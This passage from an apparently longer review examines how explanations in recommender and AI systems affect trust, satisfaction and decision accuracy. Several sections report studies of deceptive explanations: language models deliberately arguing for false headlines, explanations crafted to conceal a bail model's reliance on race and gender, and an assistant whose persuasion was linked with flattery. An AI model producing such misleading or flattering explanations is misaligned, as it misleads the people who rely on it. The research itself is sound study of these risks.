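Researchers can test whether their scales measure distinct qualities, which is known as discriminant validity. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* reports such a test, which is rare, for its experiment on fake reviews. For each of six reviews, 166 people compared an explanation in sentences with one that highlighted words, and said which was better on qualities including trust, satisfaction, understandability, decision support and persuasiveness.

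The researchers calculated the heterotrait–monotrait ratio, which compares the correlations between questions from different scales to the correlations between questions from the same scale. A ratio above about 0.85 or 0.90 suggests that two scales measure the same thing. All ten pairs of these five qualities had ratios between 0.88 and 0.99. The ratio for satisfaction and understandability was 0.99, so answers about satisfaction correlated almost as strongly with answers about understandability as with other answers about satisfaction. Only mental effort was clearly distinct from the others, with ratios of 0.21 to 0.36.

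Every scale in the fake-review experiment had an alpha of at least 0.71, even though the scales overlapped. Scales can therefore be reliable without being distinct, so Balog and Radlinski's alphas cannot show whether their raters could tell the goals apart. The experiment may exaggerate the overlap, though, because people compared two explanations side by side, and someone with a clear favourite could choose it on every question.

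### Varying the parts of an explanation separately

"Trust texts" and "effectiveness texts" differ in content, length, style and film at once. A factorial experiment keeps the film the same and varies parts of the explanation independently. For example, a researcher could show people a sentence about the method, a sentence about the plot, both or neither.

With 240 participants, 120 would see the sentence about the method and 120 would not, and the same would be true of the sentence about the plot. Every participant helps measure both effects. The researcher can also see whether the sentences interact, as they might if each helps alone but the two together are too long.

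*From latent factors to language* (Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues, 2025) came close to this design in a study of 326 people. Its recommender represents each person as a mixture of five types of viewer, such as a fan of epic films. A language model wrote explanations from the recommender's internal data for one group, from films the person had liked for another, and from both for a third. A fourth group got no explanation.

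Explanations that mentioned films people had liked scored slightly higher on perceived transparency than the faithful explanations, which were written from the recommender's data, even though the recommender did not work by matching new films to old favourites. The faithful explanations were at a disadvantage because the language model was told not to mention the recommender's method. The difference in perceived transparency was not accompanied by a significant difference in trust or persuasiveness.

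Combining the two sources of information made explanations less satisfying than using either one alone. Some participants could not see the connection between the films. This looks like an interaction between two parts of an explanation, but Manderlier and colleagues could not calculate it in full because the group that received no explanations did not answer the questions about them.

### Do newer studies confirm the pattern?

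Recent studies agree that ratings for different goals tend to rise together, but not that transparency and scrutability vary separately from the other goals. The fake-review experiment counted a question about transparency as part of understandability, which was almost indistinguishable from satisfaction. Manderlier and colleagues' results fit the original pattern better, since transparency changed while trust and persuasiveness showed no clear difference.

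Feng and colleagues used Balog and Radlinski's seven statements in a randomised experiment with 759 people. GPT-4 Turbo wrote either a generic explanation of a film or one that connected it to films the person had seen. The researchers averaged transparency, trust and scrutability into one score. The connected version raised this score by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale compared with no explanation, after allowing for differences between participants. Two other scores, one for persuasiveness and satisfaction and one mainly for effectiveness and efficiency, each rose by about 0.17, but these increases were not statistically significant.

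The experiment therefore found no conflict between these groups of goals. But because Feng and colleagues averaged trust with transparency and scrutability, it cannot confirm that trust belongs with persuasiveness and satisfaction, as Balog and Radlinski's correlations suggest.

Wardatzky and colleagues, whose experiment found that people preferred explanations containing invented facts, also had 14 language models rate explanations on the same six qualities. People and models differed most clearly on scrutability, which was strongly correlated with the other qualities in the human ratings but almost uncorrelated with them in the models' ratings. The correlation between scrutability and persuasiveness was 0.55 higher among people than among models.

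The language models came closer to Balog and Radlinski's human raters than the new human raters did, perhaps because the questions differed. Balog and Radlinski asked whether people could give feedback on how well the recommender had understood their preferences. Wardatzky and colleagues asked whether the explanation would help people identify wrong recommendations, and their participants were judging films recommended to somebody else. People who could not know whether a recommendation was wrong may have relied on their overall impression.

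These 14 language models produced almost nine million ratings. On average, they ranked the five versions that people also rated in a similar order to people. But a model's ratings could match people's average for every goal and still show misleading correlations between goals. The models also showed halo effects, since all of them changed their ratings of a film's quality when only the explanation changed.

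### Comparing ratings with behaviour

Researchers can measure some goals by observing what people do. They can measure persuasiveness by clicks, efficiency by the time people take, and effectiveness by whether people change their opinion of an item after trying it. They can test transparency by asking people to predict the system's next output, and scrutability by planting an error and seeing who corrects it. Trust, however, is an attitude. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* cites advice to measure trust with questionnaires and reliance with behaviour, such as how often people follow the system or delegate a decision to it.

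Measuring one goal by questionnaire and another by behaviour reduces the risk that a participant's generous mood will raise both scores. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, did this with 189 people who chose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. After each of ten practice cases, one group received useful explanations, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another group received placebic explanations, which merely repeated that the correct age would pay the most, and a third received none. Everyone then solved ten more cases without help.

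People who had read useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, while those who had read placebic explanations missed it by 3.05 years. Yet the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI. A satisfaction questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference in what they had learned.

The same experiment shows how correlations can mislead. People who were more satisfied with the practice section made smaller errors in the test (a correlation of −0.39), but this does not establish that making practice more satisfying would improve performance. Satisfaction with practice did not differ significantly between the three groups, even though performance did. Participants also saw their errors during the test and rated the practice section afterwards, so doing well may have made them more satisfied.

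Watching people use a system can reveal conflicts too. In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026) observed seven people searching for laptops with a chatbot that could explain its ranking. Participants gave high ratings for ease and satisfaction, but the ranking explanation caused the most severe usability problem. Seven people are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but the study shows that users can rate a system well even when it has a severe usability problem.

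### Mediation analysis and its assumptions

Suppose that adding a sentence to an explanation changes people's trust. Mediation analysis tries to separate the change that comes about through transparency from the change that comes about in other ways. In its simplest form, it uses two equations:

perceived transparency = constant + *a* × sentence + error

trust = constant + *c* × sentence + *b* × perceived transparency + error

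The variable "sentence" is 1 for people who saw the sentence and 0 for those who did not. The product *ab* is the indirect effect, the part of the change in trust that passes through transparency. The direct effect is *c*, and the total effect is *c* + *ab*.

*Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (2025), a database of research findings, describes an example from Ngo's study of fake-news detection and social recommendations. In that study, transparency was related to people's intention to use a system through trust and certainty. Intention was highest at a middle level of transparency, forming an upside-down U that a straight-line model like the one above could not represent.

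Random assignment shows what the sentence does to transparency and to trust. It does not show what transparency does to trust, because nobody assigned people to feel that a system was transparent. Interpreting *ab* as an indirect effect therefore requires further assumptions:

- Nothing else affects both perceived transparency and trust, apart from variables that the analysis includes.
- Trust does not affect perceived transparency. This would fail if people who already trust a system assume that they understand it.
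- The two questionnaires measure different things. If they overlap, *b* will be large whatever the explanation does.
- The equations have the right form. For instance, transparency must affect trust equally with and without the sentence.

In the invented film ratings, transparency has no effect on trust. The film people saw produces the entire relation between the two, but an analyst who did not know which films people had seen would mistake that relation for an effect. The sentence raises transparency by 1 point, so *a* = 1. Among people who saw the same text, those who rated transparency 2 points higher also rated trust 2 points higher, so *b* = 1. The sentence's total effect on trust is −0.5, so *c* = −1.5. The analyst would therefore report that transparency raised trust by 1 point and that the sentence lowered it by 1.5 points in some other way.

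Some researchers avoid causal language. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a study of AI translation, models paths from perceived quality to perceived intelligence and from perceived intelligence to trust. It calls these paths "concurrent associations" because the model alone cannot show which impression came first or whether one caused another.

A stronger test of whether understanding builds trust would change people's understanding without changing the explanation. Researchers could give everyone the same explanation and randomly assign half to practise predicting the system's outputs, with feedback. A prediction test before the trust questionnaire would show whether the practice had improved understanding. If understanding rose and trust did not, understanding would be an unlikely route to trust in that setting. If both rose, the case would be stronger but still incomplete,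 because practice might also increase trust by making the system familiar.

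## When do satisfying or persuasive explanations lead to worse decisions?

Researchers can measure whether an explanation is satisfying or persuasive as soon as someone has read it. For example, they can ask whether the person liked the explanation of a film recommendation and wants to watch the film. To measure effectiveness, the goal of helping people decide well, they have to wait until the person has watched the film and can say whether it was a good choice.

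### Rating an item before and after trying it

Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, proposed a measure with three steps:

1. The person reads the explanation and rates how much they expect to like the item.
2. The person tries the item.
3. The person rates the item again.

The error is the rating before minus the rating after. A positive error means that the explanation oversold the item, and a negative error means that it undersold it. With *n* items, there are two ways to average the errors:

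mean signed error = sum of (before − after) / *n*

mean absolute error = sum of |before − after| / *n*

Suppose a woman rates two films on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations lead her to expect a 6 from a thriller that she later rates 4, and a 3 from a comedy that she later rates 5. Her errors are +2 and −2, so her mean signed error is 0 and her mean absolute error is 2. On average, the explanations made her expect neither too much nor too little, but she misjudged both films. If she'd had time for only one, she would have picked the thriller and enjoyed it less than she would have enjoyed the comedy.

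Bilgic and Mooney averaged the signed errors, which lets overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so they also checked whether the two sets of ratings were correlated. Tintarev and Masthoff averaged the absolute errors as well as the signed ones. Neither average reflects how much a mistake matters to the person who makes it. Earlier work by Tintarev and Masthoff found that people considered overestimates less helpful than underestimates, and that overestimates mattered more for expensive products such as cameras than for cheap ones such as films.

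### Explanations that sell

The before-and-after measure was a response to research that had tested only persuasion. Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000), in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, showed 21 explanations to users of the film site MovieLens and asked how likely they would be to see a film given each one. The most persuasive was a bar chart of the ratings that people with similar tastes had given the film. Mentioning a favourite actor was also persuasive, although reactions varied widely. The experiment could not show whether people who were keen to see a film would have enjoyed it.

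Bilgic and Mooney tested a similar bar chart, showing how readers with similar tastes had rated a book. They compared it with a list of keywords that connected the book to the reader's tastes, and with a list of the reader's own past ratings that had most influenced the recommendation. People rated each book after seeing an explanation, then again after reading about the book online, though not the book itself. The bar chart led them to overestimate the books, while the other two styles led to more accurate expectations. This is probably because the system recommends books that similar readers liked, so the chart nearly always looks good and does little to help a reader pick out suitable books.

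Bilgic and Mooney argued that an explanation's effectiveness matters more than its persuasiveness in the long run, because people come to trust a service that helps them choose well. A shop that persuades a customer to buy a disappointing book may lose that customer's next purchase.

However, a favourable chart does not always make people overrate a product. Tintarev and Masthoff expected a chart of customer ratings to inflate people's opinions of cameras, but it did not. Some participants complained that six reviews were too few, or that a camera nobody disliked was suspicious. They took a chart more seriously when some of the ratings were poor.

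Detailed explanations can also satisfy people. Gedikli, Jannach and Ge (2014), in *How Should I Explain?*, compared ten types of explanation for film recommendations. Clouds of keywords about a film's content scored particularly well on satisfaction and perceived transparency, even though they took more effort to read. The researchers recommended using information about items' content to help people judge them.

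### Do personalised explanations help people choose?

Tintarev and Masthoff expected people to prefer explanations tailored to their interests and to judge items better with them. They tested this in four experiments, each with 33 to 48 people in the analysis. Participants first said which features mattered to them, such as the actors in a film or the price of a camera. The researchers then chose items at random so that people would judge bad matches as well as good ones.

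Each participant received one of three kinds of explanation:

- **Baseline:** a fact that did not describe the item's features, such as whether a film was on a list of the most popular films.
- **Generic:** a few features, chosen without regard to the person's interests.
- **Personalised:** the features that the person had said were important. For films, it also pointed out favourite actors and unwanted genres.

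People rated each item before and after trying it. They also rated how good the explanation was, as a measure of satisfaction, and could answer "no opinion" to any question. In the first three experiments, trying an item meant reading its Amazon reviews, and in the fourth it meant watching a short film.

These are the average results for the baseline, generic and personalised explanations, in that order. Satisfaction is on a scale from 1 to 7, and error is the mean absolute error. The last column shows how often people had no opinion of the item after reading the explanation.

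| Experiment | Satisfaction | Error | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films 1 (reviews) | 2.38 / 2.50 / 3.09 | 1.38 / 1.14 / 1.40 | 9% / 7% / 3% |
| Films 2 (reviews) | – / 2.72 / 3.31 | – / 0.96 / 1.33 | – / 4% / 15% |
| Cameras (reviews) | 2.83 / 2.38 / 3.27 | 1.77 / 1.14 / 1.88 | 24% / 17% / 2% |
| Short films (watched) | 2.55 / 3.51 / 3.21 | 1.09 / 1.78 / 1.69 | 29% / 7% / 11% |

The second experiment has no baseline results because most of the people in that group rushed through the task or dropped out.

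The conflict between satisfaction and accuracy is clearest for cameras. Compared with generic explanations, personalised ones raised satisfaction from 2.38 to 3.27 but also raised the error by about 65%, from 1.14 to 1.88. Both differences were statistically significant. In the first two film experiments, average satisfaction and error were also higher with personalised explanations, but the differences in error were not statistically significant, and the difference in satisfaction was significant only in the first experiment.

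People in both groups tended to underestimate the cameras, with a mean signed error of −1.08 for personalised explanations and −0.78 for generic ones, so overselling does not explain the result for cameras. Personalisation seems instead to have made people more ready to form an opinion without making the opinion more accurate. Almost everyone who read about the features they cared about felt able to judge the camera, whereas people who read the generic explanation answered "no opinion" for one camera in six.

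Those refusals could also have distorted the comparison. The errors include only cameras that people were willing to rate, so the generic group may have skipped the hardest ones. A rough calculation can test this. Suppose each "no opinion" counts as an error of size *x*:

generic error = 0.833 × 1.14 + 0.167*x*

personalised error = 0.984 × 1.88 + 0.016*x*

The two are equal when *x* is about 6, the largest error possible on a seven-point scale. If the refusals count as a smaller error, the generic explanations still do better.

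A more serious weakness is that nobody used the cameras. Of the 370 customer reviews, 326 were positive, so the final ratings partly reflect how enthusiastic the reviewers were. An explanation could have given someone a sensible view of a camera and still counted as wrong because the reviews were too generous.

### What happened when people watched the films

The fourth experiment removed that weakness, and its results only partly agree with the earlier ones. Personalised explanations did not increase satisfaction. Their average rating was 3.21, compared with 3.51 for generic explanations, and the difference was not significant. Errors were also similar, at 1.69 for personalised explanations and 1.78 for generic ones. The experiment therefore did not reproduce the trade-off that personalisation had produced for cameras.

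But the most satisfying explanations again did not produce the most accurate expectations. The baseline, which indicated only whether the film was among the top 50 short films on the Internet Movie Database, was the least satisfying and had the smallest error.

The choice of films may partly explain this result. Eleven of the 15 were animations, in which a favourite actor might only be heard, and participants did not know many of the actors and directors. Naming them counted as personalisation but told participants little. Tintarev and Masthoff concluded that personalisation pleases people only when the information means something to them.

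The baseline's small error is also less impressive than it looks, because people who read it had no opinion 29% of the time. Its advantage disappears if each no-opinion response counts as an error of about 4, by the same calculation as for the cameras. Many of those who did answer chose the middle of the scale, which limits how wrong they could be.

Suppose people's final ratings of films are spread evenly from 1 to 7. Someone who knows nothing about the films will have an average error of (3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 7 = 1.71 if they always predict 4, and 2.29 if they guess at random. So an explanation that leaves people lukewarm will seem more effective than one that gives them strong, mistaken expectations, even if it teaches them nothing about the films. Tintarev and Masthoff therefore advise researchers to report how the ratings were distributed and how many people declined to answer.

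The experiment also shows why the absolute error is necessary. The generic explanations had a mean signed error of −0.08, the closest to zero of the three, but the largest mean absolute error. People overestimated some films and underestimated others by similar amounts, as in the example of the thriller and the comedy.

Together, the four experiments are good evidence that satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring effectiveness. They are weaker evidence that making explanations more satisfying makes decisions worse, because the groups were small and only the camera experiment found significant differences in both satisfaction and effectiveness between generic and personalised explanations.

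### When the provider chooses the explanation

The researchers in these experiments wanted people to judge items accurately, but a company may have a different goal. Persuasive explanations are somewhat less accurate about the model than descriptive ones because they are adapted to suit their readers. A teacher might adapt an explanation this way to help a student understand, but a lender might do it to avoid a complaint.

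A lender can even mislead an applicant without saying anything false. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou examine what they call the disagreement problem, in which different methods can explain the same decision differently and there is often no single true reason to check them against. In their example, a bank prefers customers from one demographic group. It could tell a rejected applicant, "If you had belonged to a different group, you would have received the loan," or it could say that the applicant would have received the loan with twice the income.

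Both statements are counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different outcome, and both can be true of the same model. But an applicant who hears about the group may challenge the bank, while one who hears about income may spend years trying to earn more.

Goethals and colleagues use a rejected applicant from Australian credit data to illustrate how much choice a provider has in explaining a decision. One algorithm changed only the entry for the applicant's bank account, another changed only the entry for other investments, and others changed several entries at once. By switching between algorithms, a provider could include any of the features in the explanation.

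Goethals and colleagues describe three ways to exploit this freedom without changing the model or its data. A provider can switch to another type of explanation, adjust the settings of the method it already uses, or take advantage of methods that give several answers or a different answer each time they run.

Running a method repeatedly can be surprisingly effective. Suppose a method mentions the applicant's demographic group in 80% of its runs, and the runs are independent. A bank that runs it once has a 20% chance of getting an explanation that leaves the group out. If it can run the method ten times and stop when it likes the answer, its chance is

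1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The applicant sees one explanation and has no way to know how many the bank discarded.

Goethals and colleagues list three motives for choosing explanations in this way: avoiding liability, promoting the provider's own beliefs and increasing profit. They also point out that having many explanations may help some people, such as engineers fixing their own company's model or a loan applicant who receives more than one. The harm arises when the provider's interests differ from the recipient's and only the provider sees the alternatives.

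Their paper analyzes what providers could do and does not measure how often they do it. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *"How Do I Fool You?"*, tested whether such explanations would work on people with relevant expertise. They built a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender, then produced explanations that left both out and mentioned features correlated with them. The explanations predicted the model's decisions well, but experts who saw them were more willing to trust a model they would otherwise have found unacceptable. A person who relies on such an explanation to decide whether to use the model would not learn that it uses race and gender, which is the most important fact for that decision.

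### Deceptive explanations written by language models

Lakkaraju and Bastani misled people about how a model worked. A language model can also write a convincing argument for a wrong answer. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 589 people that tested the effect of such arguments.

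Participants rated whether news headlines were true on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then received feedback from an AI system and could revise their ratings. The feedback was a label calling the headline true or false, which some participants saw alone and others saw with an explanation by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. In both groups, some of the feedback was honest and some was deceptive. This design separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of being given a wrong answer.

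Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points. Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true headlines by a further 0.72 points.

Danry and colleagues also found that people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect how far ratings could move in each direction. Someone who first rates a true headline 4 can move up only 1 point after an honest explanation, but down 3 after a deceptive one. The comparison with bare labels does not have this problem, because both groups were pushed in the same direction.

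The quality of the argument made some difference. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if the label would follow from it, assuming the explanation were true. For an invented headline, "Coffee cures colds," the explanation "because coffee destroys every cold virus" is valid even though it is false. "Because millions of people drink coffee in winter" is invalid because, although true, it does not support the headline. For false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations led to ratings 0.35 points lower than valid ones. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

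Participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less affected by deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines more after such an explanation, perhaps because they overestimated what they knew.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) similarly found, in *When AI Persuades*, that more than 200 participants trusted persuasive explanations of wrong answers almost as much as explanations of correct ones. In both experiments the researchers made the explanations misleading on purpose, so the results show that explanations can mislead people, but not how often ordinary ones do. A model can also explain its own answer inaccurately when nobody has asked it to deceive.

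### Can persuasion help when the advice is good?

A defender of persuasive explanations can reply that people often reject good advice. If a system is usually right, an explanation that gets people to follow it should improve their decisions, even if it works by being appealing. Some evidence suggests that AI can also persuade people of the truth. The honest labels and explanations that Danry and colleagues tested increased belief in true headlines and reduced belief in false ones.

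Whether persuasion helps depends on which advice it leads people to accept. Suppose a decision has two options, so that anyone who rejects wrong advice makes the right choice. Let *p* be the proportion of the advice that is right. If persuasion raises acceptance of right advice by *r* percentage points and of wrong advice by *w* points, then

change in accuracy = *pr* − (1 − *p*)*w*

If the system is right 70% of the time and persuasion raises acceptance of both right and wrong advice by 10 points, accuracy rises by 7 − 3 = 4 points. But if acceptance rises by 5 points for right advice and 12 points for wrong advice, accuracy falls by 3.6 − 3.5 = 0.1 points.

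Persuasive explanations can harm decisions even when the system is excellent, most of all for people who can already tell good advice from bad. The doctor described earlier accepted 85 of a program's 90 right verdicts and only 2 of its 10 wrong ones, so she classified 93 cases correctly. If an explanation persuaded her to accept every verdict, she would avoid 5 of her errors but make 8 new ones, leaving 90 correct.

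Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested the reply in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* by asking 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, which was right about two thirds of the time for students and three quarters for incomes. One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

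None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the model more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, and people took longest to decide after reading them. Exaggerated language may have put readers off, so the experiment is better evidence about explanations in general than about successful persuasion.

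When Marusich and colleagues analyzed right and wrong predictions separately, they found that explanations had increased reliance on wrong predictions as much as, and sometimes more than, on right ones. By the formula above, this would leave little or no gain in accuracy. However, they had not planned this analysis, and the experiment could have missed a small improvement. For example, if reliance had risen by 5 points on both kinds of prediction, accuracy at *p* = 0.7 would have risen by only 2 points.

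Another defence of persuasion, that people will stop listening to a system that keeps misleading them, depends on whether they find out that it misled them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, assistants with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, and assistants with a record of being wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and people did not learn to favour the helpful assistant.

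These were conversations rather than explanations attached to a prediction, and Jones and colleagues found that conversations persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the answer. Flattery was the strategy most strongly associated with success, which suggests that pleasing people and persuading them can go together whether or not the advice is good.

Persuasive explanations are riskier when people get little feedback on their decisions. A viewer knows within two hours whether a film was worth watching. But an applicant who accepts a bank's explanation may never learn that a different explanation would have revealed discrimination, and a patient who accepts a treatment may never know how the alternative would have turned out.

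To show that persuasion improves decisions, an experiment would have to give everyone the same advice and randomly vary only how persuasively the system explains it. The more persuasive explanation would have to make people accept the advice more often, or the experiment would not be testing persuasion. The advice would need to be as accurate as it is in actual use, and researchers would need to report decisions separately for right and wrong advice. They would need to judge those decisions by the correct answer or by how people rate their choice after living with it. They would also need to test what happens when the system becomes less accurate, because an explanation that keeps people following it after that would turn an early benefit into a loss.

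## Does making a system more transparent raise trust in it?

A designer can show people how a system works and let them judge it for themselves, instead of trying to persuade them. Showing people how it works seems to raise their trust slightly on average, when researchers measure trust by questionnaire. But the gain varies widely between settings, and some of it may come from having an explanation at all, whatever it contains.

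### Two early studies

In 2002, Sinha and Swearingen studied five systems that recommend music. *The effects of transparency on trust* (Cramer, Evers and colleagues, 2008) reports that people in the study liked recommendations more, and felt more confident about them, when they found them easier to understand. This is a correlation, so understanding may not have caused the confidence. A recommendation of a familiar band, for example, is easy both to understand and to like.

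Cramer and colleagues tested the effect of transparency in an experiment with an art recommender for the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. Users gave artworks one to three stars, and the system looked for other works that shared properties with their favourites, such as the artist or theme. The analysis covered 60 people, who each used one of three versions:

- **No explanation (22 people):** the system showed only its recommendations.
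- **"Why" link (19 people):** a link below each recommended work opened a list of the properties it shared with works the person had rated highly.
- **Confidence rating (19 people):** a percentage below each work showed how sure the system was that it would interest the person.

Participants used the system to choose six artworks for a short talk about their taste. Cramer and colleagues measured trust with ten statements, such as "I can depend on the system", and measured acceptance of the recommendations by counting how many of the six works the system had recommended. These are the median results for the first two versions:

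| Measure | No explanation | "Why" link | Chance of a higher score with the link | One-tailed *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived transparency (1–7) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 67% | 0.025 |
| Recommended works chosen (0–6) | 1 | 2 | 70% | 0.013 |
| Trust (1–7) | 4.2 | 4.7 | 57% | 0.224 |
| Perceived competence (1–7) | 4.0 | 4.5 | 55% | 0.310 |
| Intention to use the system (1–7) | 4.5 | 5.0 | 53% | 0.352 |

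The fourth column compares a random person from each group and counts a tie as half, so 50% would mean no difference. It follows from the Mann–Whitney statistic *U* that Cramer and colleagues report for each measure:

chance of a higher score = 1 − *U* / (22 × 19)

In interviews with 21 participants, those who'd had the "why" link gave more accurate descriptions of how the system worked. But participants' own ratings of how well they understood the system were unrelated to how well they could describe it.

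Cramer and colleagues also asked all participants to imagine choosing a free print from another part of the collection, either by browsing a catalogue for two minutes or by letting the system suggest three works. Eleven of the 22 people without explanations chose the system, as did 10 of the 19 with the link. The confidence ratings had no significant effect on trust or acceptance.

Cramer and colleagues concluded that explanations made people accept more recommendations but didn't make them trust the system more. Both findings are uncertain. With groups this small, the 57% for trust has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so the "why" link could have raised trust considerably or lowered it a little. The result for acceptance would not be significant after a strict correction for testing five outcomes, which would require a *p* below 0.01. The researchers also excluded people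 who never clicked the link, so those who remained in the group with the link may have been the participants most interested in the recommendations.

The experiment also reproduced the earlier correlation, with those who felt they understood the system tending to trust it more across all 60 people, even though giving them explanations did not clearly raise trust. The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. People who find a system transparent often trust it, but this doesn't show that making a system more transparent creates trust.

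### Why counting studies can mislead

Nunes and Jannach tallied the findings of user studies of explanations in systems that give advice. Their tables contain seven results on trust, from six studies. In four results, explanations raised trust compared with no explanation, and in one, a fuller explanation raised it compared with a simpler one. The other two showed no effect.

Five positive results out of seven are weaker support than they appear, because a count treats large and small effects alike and ignores how precise each study was. Nunes and Jannach also accepted each study's conclusions without question. Across all the user studies they reviewed, the median was 54 participants, which is often too few to detect a modest effect.

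Suppose that an explanation raises trust by 0.4 standard deviations, and that ten teams each test it by comparing two groups of 27 people. On average, about three teams would find a statistically significant increase. A count of the results would then show three successes and seven failures, even though the explanation worked equally well every time. Each team would need about 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

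Counting can also err in the other direction if researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no effect, or if a search misses them. The tally omits Cramer and colleagues' experiment, which would have added a third neutral result. This is probably because Nunes and Jannach searched Springer's database for the keywords "explanation", "justification" or "argumentation", while Cramer and colleagues had used the keyword "transparency". The search also dates from August 2016, before most experiments on explainable AI.

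### The average correlation

A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes from many studies instead of counting how many studies found an effect. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218).

The correlation between explainability and trust is 0.196. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in trust that goes with variation in explainability, which is about 4%.

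A factor that explains a small share of the variation in trust can still have a noticeable effect. If half the people in an experiment receive an explanation, a correlation of 0.196 corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, the size assumed in the example of the ten teams. A random person with the explanation would then report more trust than a random person without it about 61% of the time. In Cramer and colleagues' experiment the figure was 57%, so their result is compatible with this average even though they found no significant effect.

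The average also conceals large differences between studies. Atf and Lewis report an I-squared of 78%, which means that about 78% of the variation in the results reflects real differences between studies and only 22% reflects chance. They estimate the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, which is a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie in this range:

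0.196 ± 1.96 × 0.095 = 0.01 to 0.38

In a new system, the relation between explanations and trust could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to about twice as strong as the average.

Atf and Lewis report their result inconsistently. They call the correlation "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, although anything from 0.1 to 0.3 is weak on the scale they cite. They also give two sets of statistics for it, first 0.196 with a *Z* (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 17.1 and later 0.194 with a *Z* of 7.68. The first confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.0112, which gives a *Z* of 17.5. This is close to the 17.1 they first report, so the 7.68 is probably a mistake.

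More importantly, the 90 studies differ in kind. Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative studies that lacked statistics, yet they report that 30 of the 90 measured trust by qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. They do not explain how they obtained correlations from these. Their figures work out to an average of about 400 participants per study, far more than a typical laboratory experiment has, so many may have been surveys.

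In a survey, a halo effect could raise people's ratings of both explainability and trust. Trust may also lead people to pay more attention to explanations, in which case the two would be correlated even if explanations did nothing to raise trust. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI fact-checking, participants who trusted the system more also used its explanations more, with a correlation of 0.26.

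*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by reviewing only experiments, 107 of them, published between 2000 and 2025. Many found that explanations increased trust, but others found no effect or a decrease, especially when the system's accuracy was low or medium. In one experiment, explanations affected trust only indirectly, through perceived transparency and the quality of the justification.

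Reinhard and colleagues describe evidence better suited to showing cause and effect, but they do not calculate an average effect. Atf and Lewis calculate an average, but it mixes causal effects with correlations that may have other causes. Both reviews suggest that explanations are more often followed by higher trust than by lower trust, but neither reliably estimates how much trust an explanation adds.

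### Does the information cause the gain?

When an explanation raises trust in an experiment, its presence may matter more than its content, as Buçinca and colleagues' argument suggests. The psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues found something similar between people in 1978. When a researcher with only five pages to copy asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information.

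*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019), the nutrition-app experiment mentioned earlier, tested whether AI explanations can work in the same way. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten received no explanation, ten placebic explanations and ten real ones.

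When the app asked for the mother's age, weight and height, the placebic version said only that the algorithm "takes them into account". The real version said that the algorithm used them to calculate figures such as her minimum calorie intake and body mass index. These are the numbers of people, out of ten, who agreed with two statements afterwards:

| Response | None | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
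| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Strongly agreed that they trusted them | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Said the app's explanations made the algorithm more understandable | 1 | 8 | 9 |

In the last row, perceived transparency rose without any real transparency. Eight of the ten people in the placebic group thought the explanations had helped them understand the algorithm, although they had learned nothing about it.

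The first two rows support different conclusions about how much the explanation's content mattered. Adding a placebic explanation raised the number of people who agreed that they trusted the algorithm by seven, and replacing it with a real one added only one more. But nine out of ten already agreed before the replacement, which left little room for improvement. The number who strongly agreed rose by three with the placebic explanation and by another three with the real one.

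Eiband and colleagues did not test for statistical significance because the groups were small. The difference between 2 and 9 out of 10 is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* of about 0.005), but the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that placebic explanations can raise trust, but poor evidence that real explanations don't raise it more.

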